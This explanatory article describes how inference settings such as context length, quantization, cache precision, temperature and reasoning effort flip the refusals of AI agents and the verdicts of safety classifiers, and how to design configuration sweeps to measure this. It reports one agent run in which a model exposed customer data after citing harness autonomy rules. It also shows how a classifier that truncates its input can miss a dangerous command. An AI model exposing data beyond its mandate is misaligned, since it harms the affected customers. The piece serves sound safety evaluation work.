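# How inference settings change the decisions of AI agents and safety classifiers, and how to measure it

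## What an inference configuration is and how it can change a decision

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every possible next token. The scores depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Inference means running the trained model to get output. Training leaves many choices open at this stage, such as how much text the model may receive, how coarsely the hardware rounds its arithmetic, and how the software picks one token from the scores. An *inference configuration* is the set of all settings that affect the output while the weights and the user's request stay the same.

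Operators choose many of these settings to save memory, time or money. For example, Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, a guide for people who run models on their own hardware, recommends capping text length to prevent memory problems. Such settings can also change a *decision*, meaning a discrete outcome such as refusing or complying, labelling a message safe or unsafe, or acting or asking first. A decision has *flipped* if it differs between two configurations on the same item. This matters because a developer may test safety under one configuration, the baseline, while users get the deployed configuration, which may be different or a mix of several. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) objects to treating the server as fixed background, because a refusal measured on a prompt sent alone is weak evidence about the same prompt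 on a busy server.

### One request through an agent

Suppose a user tells an AI office assistant with access to a company's files to "clear out last year's invoices". The assistant must either delete a folder or first ask which invoices the user means. The software around the assistant's model, called the *harness*, gives the model tools, manages its text and runs its steps.

The harness starts with *context assembly*, in which it selects, cuts, summarises and orders the text that will go to the model. The system prompt comes near the top and contains the developer's standing instructions, which might include a rule against deleting files without confirmation. Notes from earlier sessions, the conversation so far and file contents follow, with the user's five words somewhere among them. Anthropic's *컨텍스트 윈도우 살펴보기* (roughly, "exploring the context window") simulates a session with a coding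 agent in which the system prompt takes 4,200 tokens and a memory file another 680, all loaded automatically. The settings at this stage include how many old turns to keep, when to summarise them and which end to cut when space runs out. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first, which Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes as "first in, first out".

A server then receives the assembled text. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has well over a hundred options. By default, it runs a model published in 32-bit numbers at 16 bits. The operator can also quantize the model, which stores its numbers in even fewer bits, often 4, and so rounds them more coarsely. Quantization is a borderline case under the definition above because it alters the stored weights, but it counts as an inference setting because operators use it to serve what they regard as the same model.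 The key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens already processed so that the server doesn't have to recompute them, has its own precision. In vLLM this normally matches the model's precision, but a few models default to an 8-bit cache. Finally, the server groups requests from different users into a batch and computes them together. The batch size depends largely on traffic, so it may not be something anyone chose.

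The main setting inside the model on current systems is reasoning effort, which governs how much text the model generates to work through a problem before and between its visible outputs. OpenAI lists values from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Defaults differ between versions. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* gives medium as the default for models before GPT-5.1 and none for GPT-5.1 itself. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, a request that omits the setting runs one level lower on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Claude Opus 5. A developer who changes only the model's name therefore changes both the weights and the effort, and cannot tell which of them changed a decision. *Effort* also warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a check in long agent prompts, which is the kind of behaviour that matters in the invoice example.

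The effort level a user selects may not reach the model. A bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, *BYOK does not send the "reasoning_effort" parameter for GPT-5.6 models*, describes requests that the editor sent without the selected effort level. This is one user's account, but anyone can repeat the check by inspecting the outgoing request.

The software then uses the model's scores to pick a token. At temperature 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), and higher temperatures give the other tokens a better chance. The random seed is the starting number for the pseudo-random draws, so the same seed and the same scores give the same text. By default, vLLM sets the seed to 0 and takes its sampling settings from files that come with the model, so an operator who changes nothing is still using settings that others chose. Operators may be unable to change these settings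 on hosted models. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table that users compiled on OpenAI's forum, indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings.

Suppose the drawn text is a command to delete the folder. Many deployments pass it to a *safety classifier*, a second model that labels a prompt, response or action as safe or unsafe. The classifier produces a score, and the software treats the command as unsafe if the score reaches a set threshold. A lower threshold blocks more actions, including harmless ones. If the command passes, the harness runs it, or asks the user to confirm first if that setting is on.

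The result of the command then goes back into the context for the next step, and the loop repeats. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median telecom task in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, takes about 16 agent turns. One request therefore goes through the whole chain many times, and a decision can flip on each pass.

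### Three lengths under one name

"Context length" can mean three different quantities in this chain, and a study that varies one of them has not tested the others.

The *context window* is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model or its server accepts at once. The model's design sets an upper limit, but the server may allow less, and in vLLM the limit covers the prompt and the output together. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, sets the default according to the graphics card's memory. Its *Context length* documentation lists defaults of 4k tokens for less than 24 GiB, 32k for 24 to 48 GiB, and 256k for more than that. The same model can therefore have a window 64 times larger on one machine than on another. The documentation recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, and the 4k default is too small to hold a system prompt the size of the one in Anthropic's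 simulation.

*Context fill* is the amount of text in the window when the model makes a decision, and it grows with every turn. A fuller window may change the decision. Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count rises, an effect it calls "context rot". Enlarging the window without adding text ordinarily changes nothing for a request that already fit.

The safety classifier has its own context window, which may be shorter than the agent's. Suppose the server allows 128,000 tokens, the agent has accumulated 40,000 when it proposes the deletion, and the classifier accepts 8,000. The classifier can then read at most a fifth of what led up to the command. If the software cuts the end of the text to make it fit, it removes the command, and a verdict of "safe" applies only to the earlier text.

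### The decision margin

Most explanations of why a change of settings flips the decision on one item but not on a similar one use the *decision margin*, the gap between the model's scores for the two competing decisions. For a choice between refusing and complying, the margin is m = score(refuse) − score(comply). The model favours refusal while m is positive, and the decision changes when m changes sign. For a classifier, the corresponding quantity is the distance between its score and its threshold. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses this measure.

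Consider two prompts that a model refuses at baseline, and a change of settings that happens to lower both margins by 0.3.

| Prompt | Score for refusing | Score for complying | Margin | Margin after the change | Decision after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | refuse |
| B | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | comply |

An evaluation that recorded only the two refusals would have entered A and B as identical results.

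Real disturbances differ from item to item, so it helps to treat them as noise. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) does this for quantized reward models, which score candidate answers so that software can pick the better one. If the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability of a flip is Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.3, prompt B flips about 37% of the time and prompt A practically never. In a set of 1,000 prompts, with 950 like A and 50 like B, about 18 decisions should flip, all of them on prompts like B. The overall flip rate is below 2%, which looks stable even though more than a third of the decisions on prompts like B have changed.

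The measurements support the claim that flips concentrate where margins are thin more strongly than they support the exact formula for how many decisions will flip. Across 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit quantizer, Shewale and colleagues found that between 89% and 100% of flips occurred where the original margin was less than 2σ. The share of decisions in that zone fell from 24.9% in a model of 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% in one of 8 billion, so rounding noise could easily flip far more of the smaller model's decisions. But the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 cases, and for one language model acting as a judge it predicted too few, 23.6% compared with an actual 37.6%.

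Khan and Tiwari (2026) found a similar result in *Sirius-Tiamat*, using a small model that chooses among named options. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits, a randomly chosen item whose decision flipped had a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen stable item about 91% of the time. A milder change, from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, altered 0.2% of decisions on items like those the model was trained on and 2.2% on unfamiliar public test questions. The model scores near chance on the unfamiliar questions, so it may well have many small margins there. A safety test that used only familiar prompts would have understated the change on unfamiliar questions by a factor of 11.

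Agents show a similar concentration. Jang and colleagues ran Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks and found that 4-bit quantization raised the share of its tool calls that named a tool outside its list from 19.5% to 38.3%. Only 0.18% of the bad calls named a tool that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called. Qwen-3.6-27B rarely made this error before quantization, and its rate rose only from 0.38% to 0.47%. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise tips choices the model already sometimes got wrong. On this account, the right and wrong options were nearly tied, but they infer this from the error rates. A related Gemma model rose only from 19.3% to 23.1%, a change within the statistical noise, so a high initial error rate is not enough by itself to produce a large increase.

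The worked example also assumed that items flip independently. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) considers a case in which a single layer of the network governs refusal. The margins of all refused prompts would then come from the same internal geometry and lie close together, so a modest increase in noise could make a large share of the refusals liable to flip at once.

### What a setting can change

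Settings act on a decision in different ways, and the margin makes the differences plain.

Some settings, such as truncation, summarising and the number of earlier turns kept, change the model's input. Their effect can be large. If the harness cuts the sentence that forbids deletion without confirmation, the input no longer contains the reason to ask first, and even a margin of 3.0 does not prevent the decision from changing.

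Other settings (number format, quantization, cache precision and batch size) change how the model computes on identical text. Their effect often resembles noise. Computers round after each addition, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and batch size can alter the order. Kadadekar points out that temperature 0 therefore does not guarantee identical scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, 2026) found that run-to-run variation was substantial for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A tiny error can still have large consequences if it swaps one token for another, because every later token depends on the text before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces diverging answers under greedy decoding to such swaps, and reports that the top two tokens are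 often nearly tied in reasoning models.

Some changes to computation are larger, however. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, and an operator can reduce computing time by using fewer. *SafeStart* (2026) reports that harmful requests succeeded 1.27% of the time with eight or six active experts, 2.54% with four and 31.57% with two. Much of the increase at two experts may reflect incoherent output rather than less safe behavior. Of the 147 responses that changed from safe to unsafe, 67 were degenerate output, and a second automated judge measured a rise of only 1.48 percentage points.

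Temperature and seed change only how an output is drawn, not the margin at that step. Suppose the scores in the table are logits (the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities) and only two outcomes are possible. At temperature 1, the model then complies with prompt B on about 47% of draws and with prompt A on about 5%, even without any disturbance. Changing a classifier's threshold also acts after scoring, by moving the cutoff that the software compares the score with. Reasoning effort is harder to categorize because it controls generation, but the extra text it produces becomes part of the model's input when it decides. Anthropic lets ordinary Claude users choose the effort level from a menu, so a single product can run several configurations at once.

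Changing the inference configuration is different from rewording a request. If a tester replaces "clear out" with "permanently delete", the input has changed, and a different decision may be correct. A configuration change leaves the user's words alone, and the user generally can't notice it. Context assembly can involve either kind of change. A harness that drops an old file from the context changes the configuration, while one that paraphrases the user's latest message rewords the request, so comparing outputs with and without the paraphrase mixes the effects of configuration and wording.

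## Designing a configuration sweep

A configuration sweep runs the same test items under several inference configurations and compares the decisions. Each combination of settings is a *cell*. Sweeps are hard to design because each added setting multiplies the number of cells, so a handful of settings can produce more cells than a tester can run. Software also often changes one setting when the tester changes another, so two cells may differ in ways the tester didn't intend.

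### From the claim to the cells

The tester starts by writing down the decision and the claim to be tested. The claim "The assistant refuses requests for malware as often late in a long session as in a new one" names a decision, a setting and a comparison, whereas "The assistant is safe" is too vague to test. The claim should also specify how to score repeated runs, because the scoring rule can change the headline figure substantially. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 tasks that each contain an opportunity for harm, such as leaking a password. It ran every task four times on 51 combinations of model and harness. Among tasks the agents had shown they could handle, 46.0% of single runs ended in harm. The figure rises to 55.0% if a task counts as harmful when any of its four runs did harm.

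The next step is to list every setting in the deployed configuration, including those nobody chose. For the office assistant with the invoice request, the list would cover everything from context assembly to the classifier's threshold. It would also record how full the context window usually is when the assistant acts. If users can change a setting, the list should include how often they do.

Then the tester picks a baseline. If the goal is to check whether an old safety result still holds, the baseline should match the conditions of that result as closely as possible, and the deployed configuration should be a separate cell. The choice of baseline matters most in designs that change one setting at a time, because they measure every effect only relative to the baseline.

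The levels of a setting, meaning the values it takes in the sweep, should include the software's default, the deployed value and, for any setting with a limit, a point on each side of that limit. OpenCode and Pi, two of the harnesses that Feng and colleagues used, ran with a context window of 65,536 tokens. A sweep with fills of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens might show that decisions changed between the two, but not whether they changed gradually or all at once at the limit. Below the limit, fills that double each time (4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and so on) cover a wide range with few cells.

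Every cell should run identical items, so that the tester can see which decisions changed as well as how the totals changed. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel. They gave each simulated participant a fixed seed that determined its questions, so every model faced the same ones. It also helps to run the cells in rounds, as Feng and colleagues did, finishing one repetition of every cell before starting the next. If a hosted service changes during the experiment, all the cells are then affected, not just the last few.

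The baseline needs repeats because decisions can differ between two runs of the same configuration. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a flip rate of 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B even at temperature 0, so a 5% difference between two configurations of that model could be ordinary variation. Individual decisions can vary even when the overall rate is stable. In the data of Feng and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max's overall rate of harm had a standard deviation of only 0.60 percentage points across four repetitions, but in 286 of its 964 combinations of task and harness, some runs did harm and others did not.

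The sweep should also include capability controls, which are harmless items run in the same cells. Without them, a setting that breaks the agent looks like one that makes it safer. Feng and colleagues pair each risky task with a harmless twin. In one task, a required code check always fails, and the agent must not merge the code anyway. In the twin, the check passes and merging is fine. If an agent can't merge code at all, its not merging in the risky task isn't evidence of restraint, so they score safety only on tasks whose twin the agent completed in all four runs. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B in the Claude Code harness, only 51.9% of tasks qualified.

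In a sweep, a setting that damages capability also changes which tasks count under this rule, so the cells no longer contain the same items. The remedy is to compare two cells only on items that qualify in both, as Feng and colleagues did with successive versions of a model. They also concede that when an agent fails a task's harmless twin, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may have refused the twin rather than been unable to do it.

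Finally, the tester records the settings that actually took effect in each cell.

### Which combinations to run

Suppose a sweep covers five context fills, two temperatures, two cache precisions, and reasoning on or off. A *full factorial* design runs every combination, for a total of 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 cells. With 500 items and five repeats, each cell needs 2,500 runs and the whole sweep needs 100,000. Adding a harmless twin for every item would double the number of runs.

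A *one-at-a-time* design changes a single setting from the baseline in each additional cell. It has 8 cells (the baseline, four other fills, and one change each for temperature, cache precision and reasoning) and needs 20,000 runs. The results are easy to read, and *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* calls this the most popular practice in the published literature on how models respond to their inputs. But it skips 32 of the 40 combinations, all those in which two or more settings change together.

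Varying one setting at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as settings are added. Saltelli, a critic of the practice, calculates that with ten inputs it leaves 99.75% of them unexplored. The calculation treats the possible combinations as a ten-dimensional cube. All the one-at-a-time points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball fills only 0.25% of the volume. The figure assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to a sweep of mostly on-off choices, but the underlying objection still applies. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues insist that a sensitivity analysis must let inputs vary over their whole range.

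A *fractional factorial* design runs a carefully chosen part of the full grid. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, give an example with four two-level settings. They code the levels as −1 and +1 and keep only the 8 of the 16 cells whose codes multiply to +1. If our tester keeps just the shortest and longest fills, this half of the grid takes 20,000 runs, the same as the one-at-a-time design. But it estimates each effect by comparing four cells with four others instead of one with one, which halves the standard error if the errors in the cells are independent.

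The drawback is *aliasing*, which means some effects always vary together in the chosen cells, so the data can't separate them. In this half, the interaction between length and temperature shares an estimate with the interaction between cache precision and reasoning. Each setting's own effect shares its estimate only with an interaction among the other three. Woods and Lewis cite substantial evidence from physical experiments that such higher-order interactions tend to matter less, but this may not hold for language models.

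Statisticians grade these designs by *resolution*. At resolution III, at least one single-setting effect is mixed with an interaction between two settings. The eight-cell design has resolution IV, which separates single-setting effects from two-setting interactions but mixes some of those interactions with one another. Resolution V separates all of these effects but usually needs too many cells for a first pass. For a long list of settings, a Plackett–Burman design can estimate the effects of 11 settings from only 12 cells, though each estimate is also shifted by a third of the size of each of 45 possible two-setting interactions.

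*Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* describes the Morris method, which repeats the one-at-a-time step from several random starting points. From each starting point, the tester changes every setting in turn and records how much the output changes. With d settings and r starting points, this takes (d + 1)r cells. The mean of a setting's recorded changes shows how much the setting matters, but increases and decreases can cancel, so the tester should also average the absolute values. The standard deviation of the recorded changes shows whether the setting's effect depends on the starting point.

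A large standard deviation may indicate an interaction or an effect that curves over the setting's range, and Woods and Lewis note that the method can't distinguish the two. A setting with only two levels can't show a curve, so the remaining explanations are interaction and noise. Noise is a real possibility here because Morris designed the method for deterministic programs. The repeated baseline shows how much spread to expect from noise alone.

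Morris used three or four starting points, while later researchers have discussed 10 to 50. For our four settings, ten starting points would take 50 cells, more than the full grid. The method is more useful when there are many settings. Fifteen on-off settings have 32,768 combinations, but four starting points would take only 64 cells.

| Design for the example | Cells | Runs | What it shows about interactions |
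|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 8 | 20,000 | Nothing |
| Half fraction, two fills | 8 | 20,000 | Two-setting interactions, mixed in pairs |
| Full factorial, two fills | 16 | 40,000 | All of them, at the two fills |
| Morris, four starting points | 20 | 50,000 | That a setting may interact, but not with which other |
| Full factorial, five fills | 40 | 100,000 | All of them |

### When two settings interact

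An interaction exists when the effect of one setting depends on the level of another. Consider some invented refusal rates on harmful requests:

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | 95% | 93% |
| Long context | 85% | 71% |

A one-at-a-time sweep from the top-left cell shows that a higher temperature lowers the refusal rate by 2 percentage points and a longer context lowers it by 10. Adding the two losses predicts a rate of 95 − 2 − 10 = 83% for the last cell, which the sweep never runs. The true rate is 71%, so the model complies with 29% of harmful requests in that cell rather than the 17% the tester would expect. A sweep that started from the long-context cell would also have measured a 14-point drop from raising the temperature, instead of 2.

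Some of this gap comes from adding percentages. Even if each setting lowers the decision margin by a fixed amount, the drops in the refusal rate need not add up. Adding the effects on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio of refusals to compliances) predicts a refusal rate of 80%, which is closer but still nine points too high. Temperature therefore lowers the refusal rate more in a long context on either scale, and a tester who reports an interaction should say which scale it refers to.

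*Sobol indices* divide the variation across a sweep among the settings and their interactions. The first-order index of a setting is the share of the output's variance that the setting accounts for by itself:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the refusal rate, X is the setting, and E[Y | X] is the average of Y at each level of X. A second-order index gives the share of the variance due to the interaction between two settings. *Assessing the Effects of Hyperparameters on Knowledge Graph Embedding Quality* (2022) defines a setting's total-order index as the sum of its first-order index and all the higher-order indices that involve it.

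With equal weights, the four cells have a mean of 86% and differ from it by 9, 7, −1 and −15 points. The total variance is the average of the squared differences, (81 + 49 + 1 + 225) / 4 = 89. The two short-context cells average 94% and the two long-context cells 78%, each 8 points from the mean, so length accounts for 8² = 64. The averages at the two temperatures are 90% and 82%, each 4 points from the mean, so temperature accounts for 4² = 16. The interaction accounts for the remaining 9. Dividing by 89 gives shares of 0.72 for length, 0.18 for temperature and 0.10 for the interaction.

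The total-order indices are 0.82 for length and 0.28 for temperature. *Assessing Ranking and Effectiveness of Evolutionary Algorithm Hyperparameters Using Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2022) uses the difference between total and first-order indices to show how much a setting interacts with the others. With only two settings, the difference is the same for both, at 0.10.

Dropping the interaction would be a mistake, even though its share is only 0.10. The interaction shifts each cell by only 3 points, but the one-at-a-time prediction uses three cells to estimate a fourth, and the four shifts add up to the full 12-point error. Sobol indices average over cells, whereas a safety claim often depends on the worst one. The indices also depend on how often each level occurs. If nine requests in ten had a short context, temperature's share would fall from 0.18 to 0.09, although the refusal rate in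 every cell would be the same. A tester should therefore publish each cell's rate alongside any indices.

### Screening before crossing

For most sweeps, it is sensible to screen many settings with relatively few runs, then cross those that changed decisions (run every combination of them). In the example, the half fraction takes 20,000 runs. If it points to length and temperature, crossing five fills with two temperatures adds 10 cells and 25,000 runs. The total of 45,000 is less than half of what the full grid needs. The second stage also tests the suspected interaction directly. With the invented figures, the screen would show an interaction, but it would take the second stage to show that it was between length and temperature rather than between cache precision and reasoning.

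The plan can fail if a setting has no effect on average but a strong effect in combination with another. Woods and Lewis call the assumption that this doesn't happen strong effect heredity, and cite evidence, mainly from industrial experiments, that it may not hold. A tester should therefore keep any setting that might be responsible for a large interaction estimate, even if its own effect is close to zero. The tester should also compare decisions item by item, because a setting can change as many refusals to compliances as compliances to refusals, leaving the refusal rate unchanged. The deployed configuration should have its own cell regardless of the screening results, since it is the one combination users are certain to encounter.

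### Changing length and nothing else

Context fill is the hardest setting to vary on its own, because adding text also adds content. In one condition, Marks and Vollberg showed models their own earlier ratings before asking for the next. The relationship between the ratings and the amounts of money then became much more linear. Marks and Vollberg attribute the change to comparison with the earlier ratings, but acknowledge that this condition also made the prompt longer. An extra condition that replaced the earlier ratings with the same number of tokens of unrelated text would have separated the two explanations.

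In a sweep that tests the effect of length, the filler should contain no instructions, refusals or harmful material. The tester can prepare one long text and cut it to each size, so that each longer version contains the shorter ones. It is better to use two types of filler, such as encyclopedia articles and the output of routine commands. If only one type changes decisions, the cause is more likely to be content than length. Real session histories are closer to actual use, but they mix length with content, so they belong in separate cells.

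The position of the filler also matters. Filler between the system prompt and the request moves the developer's rules further from the point where the model decides, and filler after the request moves the request further away as well. A simple design puts the system prompt first, the filler in the middle and the request last. A few additional cells can then put the same filler elsewhere. If their results differ, position is at least part of the cause, because the amount of filler is unchanged.

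The tester must also confirm that the software did not truncate the prompt. OpenCode and Pi allowed up to 8,192 tokens of output in the runs of Feng and colleagues. Where a server counts prompt and output toward the same limit, as vLLM does, that leaves 57,344 of the 65,536 tokens for the prompt, so a fill of 64,000 would not fit. The tester can easily check for truncation by comparing the input token count the server reports with the count for the full prompt, and by putting a distinctive phrase at each end of the filler and searching for both in the logged request. A safety classifier's input needs the same checks. Processing one request at a time is also worthwhile on a private server, because long prompts use more memory and may change how the server batches requests.

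### Requested and applied settings

The settings a tester requests may not be the ones the model uses, so a correctly designed sweep can still fail to run the intended cells. Feng and colleagues documented their runs unusually well in this respect, using software that sat between each harness and the model and recorded every exchange. Only one of the five harnesses, Mini-SWE-agent, passed on the settings they had chosen as each model's baseline. The other four sent no temperature, so the server used its own default. For Qwen3.8-27B, switching away from Mini-SWE-agent therefore raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 without anyone changing the setting.

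Reasoning effort also varied. Mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode requested medium effort from GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex requested low effort, and Pi made no request. Reasoning may still be on without a request, because some servers turn it on by default.

These differences limit what the comparison of harnesses can show. GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of eligible tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex, although it completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both. A gap this large at equal capability is strong evidence that the software around a model affects its safety, but weak evidence about which part of the software is responsible. Codex's system prompt tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the query, while Mini-SWE-agent's does not. Feng and colleagues describe a run in Codex in which another model, Kimi-K3, considered pausing before it exposed customer data, then cited the harness's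 rules on autonomy and went ahead. In another run with the same harness and instruction, it stopped. The two harnesses also differ in their tools and sampling settings, and only a sweep that varies the prompt, tools and sampling settings separately could show how much each contributes to the 48.6-point gap.

A smaller comparison had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.8 did harm in 27% of Mini-SWE-agent runs without adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason, and in 23% with it. The temperature also changed, so Feng and colleagues say they can't isolate the contribution of reasoning. Running the model with thinking on and off at the same temperature would fix this. If a model accepts only temperature 1 while it reasons, the runs without reasoning should use temperature 1 too.

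Hosted services can make it impossible to know which settings were applied. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 for all ten of their models through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers. Two of the models accept only a temperature of 1.0, the developer's documentation for a third lists its temperature as fixed, and the gateway doesn't report the value applied. The only two models they ran in every condition, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, are among these three. Comparisons between conditions within one model can still be valid if its temperature stayed the same throughout. Comparisons between models are less reliable because the models may have run at different temperatures.

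The gateway may also route the same model name to different servers or differently quantized versions over time. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), which tests 15 models through OpenRouter, holds each model's sampling settings constant so that they can't explain differences in safety between conditions. That is good practice, but it doesn't guarantee that the same server or quantized version handles every request.

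A log of outgoing requests shows which settings the harness dropped or changed, but not what the server did with the requests. Token counts can reveal more. Feng and colleagues found that when they ran Claude models in Codex, the harness discarded a signature that the provider attaches to the model's reasoning. Their translation software then removed the unsigned reasoning from later requests. The input-token count showed this, because sending the reasoning back without its signature added no tokens, while sending it with the signature did. They excluded Claude models in Codex from their main comparison.

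Temperature leaves no such trace, but a tester can send one open-ended prompt many times each at requested temperatures of 0 and 1. If the answers are equally varied at both, the setting probably had no effect. If a setting can't be checked, the results should list its value as requested but unconfirmed.

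## Measuring whether decisions changed

In an invented example, a tester sends a model the same 1,000 harmful requests under a baseline configuration and then under a new setting. The model refuses 900 at baseline. Under the new setting, it complies with 40 of those 900 and refuses 35 of the 100 it complied with before.

| | Refuses under new setting | Complies under new setting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
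| Refuses at baseline | a = 860 | b = 40 | 900 |
| Complies at baseline | c = 35 | d = 65 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | n = 1,000 |

The four inner cells give the basic measures of change.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusal rate | (c − b) / n | −0.5 points |
| Flip rate | (b + c) / n | 7.5% |
| Conditional flip rate | b / (a + b) | 4.4% |
| The same in reverse | c / (c + d) | 35% |
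| Flips by direction | b, c | 40 to compliance, 35 to refusal |

The refusal rate moves only from 90.0% to 89.5% because the flips nearly cancel. Real flips often nearly cancel too. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, graded a small model's answers to 3,380 test questions with and without an 8-bit key-value cache. The cache turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts on refusal flipped between repeated runs at temperature 0, and that these flips also nearly cancelled.

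In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu and colleagues define the conditional flip rate as the share of unsafe requests a model originally refused that it complies with after its cache is quantized. The rate counts lost refusals, the change safety testers fear most, but not flips toward refusal, which can also be a sign of damage. When Xu and colleagues cut one model's cache to 2 bits, it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. The conditional flip rate alone would not have shown that the model had lost the ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones.

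Separate denominators also show which kind of decision changes more often. In the example, 4.4% of the model's refusals became compliances, but 35% of its compliances became refusals, so the requests it complied with at baseline were probably much closer to the decision boundary.

A decision flips only when its margin changes sign, so the margin can shift a lot without affecting the flip rate. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) gives an example from a study of how models allocate medical resources between two people. Of all the combinations of model and attribute, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash information about caregiving shifted the probabilities most, but it flipped only 19% of the choices because some of the starting probabilities were well below 50%. Testers with access to the model's scores should record the margins as well as the flips.

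### Ordinary variation

Some of the 75 flips would have happened without the new setting. The repeat flip rate shows how many to expect. To measure this rate, the tester runs one configuration several times and calculates the share of items whose decision differs between two runs, averaged over every pair of runs. An item with k refusals in R runs contributes k(R − k) / [R(R − 1)/2] to the average. If the model refuses a request in four runs out of five, 4 of the 10 pairs differ and the request contributes 0.4.

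If the repeat flip rate in the example is 2%, the flip rate of 7.5% exceeds ordinary variation by 5.5 percentage points. The conditional flip rate needs its own comparison. Two baseline runs would differ on about 20 requests, with about 10 flips in each direction, so a rerun alone would produce a conditional flip rate of about 10/900, or 1.1%. It would also turn about 10 of the 100 compliances into refusals.

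Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out exactly what the excess means. They study whether medical agents act differently when only the description of a patient's demographic group changes, but the algebra holds for any two conditions. If the model refuses an item with probability p at baseline and q under the new setting, the chance that one run of each will differ is

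p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

Half of the bracketed part is the average of the repeat flip rates in the two configurations. The last term is the square of the real change in probability. If the 2% in the example is this average, the excess of 5.5 points is what we would see if the new setting switched the decision on 55 requests every time.

Because the change in probability is squared, small changes have little effect on the flip rate, even when they affect many items. A setting that lowered the probability of refusal by 10 points on every request would lower the refusal rate by 10 points but add only 1 point to the flip rate. The flip rate can therefore stay within its ordinary range even when a setting has changed decisions, so a tester also needs the refusal rate.

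The formula also requires repeats in both configurations. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time at baseline and 90% under the new setting, two baseline runs differ 48% of the time, while a baseline run and a new run differ 42% of the time. If only the baseline were repeated, the setting would seem to have no effect.

One pair of repeats is not enough to estimate ordinary variation. Rane ran an unchanged configuration three times and found that two of the runs differed on 25 of the 3,380 questions, while another pair differed on 62. When Rane used the pair with the fewest differences as the estimate, the test wrongly failed the third run. Rane recommends at least three repeats, including some with the requests in a different order, because the order also varies in real traffic.

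Different decisions by the same agent also need separate repeat flip rates. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran an agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases. Its decision on whether to escalate to intensive care differed in 2.2% of pairs of runs. Its decision on whether to urge caution with controlled substances, for which it had no criteria, differed in 17.9%. Using a single average of 8.7% as the baseline could hide real changes in the escalation decision and make ordinary variation in the controlled-substances decision look like a real change.

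Larsen's Safety Stability Index, from *The Instability of Safety*, works with any number of runs and labels. It is the share of an item's runs that agree with the commonest label:

SSI = max(n_c) / N

where n_c is the number of runs with label c and N is the total number of runs. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. In the 1,000-request example, each request has two runs, one per configuration. The 925 unchanged requests score 1 and the 75 flipped ones score 0.5, for a mean of 0.9625. That looks reassuring for a test in which 75 decisions changed, so the distribution is more informative than the mean.

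Pooling configurations also makes a change caused by the setting look the same as inconsistency that was already there. With five runs per configuration, a request that the model always refuses at baseline and never refuses under the new setting scores 0.5. A request that it refuses twice in one configuration and three times in the other gets the same score. It is better to calculate the index within each configuration, where it measures consistency, and to use the flip rate to compare configurations.

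Larsen defines "flip rate" as the share of requests whose label differs in at least one run. This rate grows with the number of runs, and the 5.1% given earlier for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 comes from five runs. When five runs disagree on a request, its labels differ in 4 to 8 of the ten pairs of runs, so the repeat flip rate between two runs must lie between 2.0% and 4.1%. That range, rather than 5.1%, is the right comparison for a flip rate between two single runs.

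### Testing the change in the refusal rate

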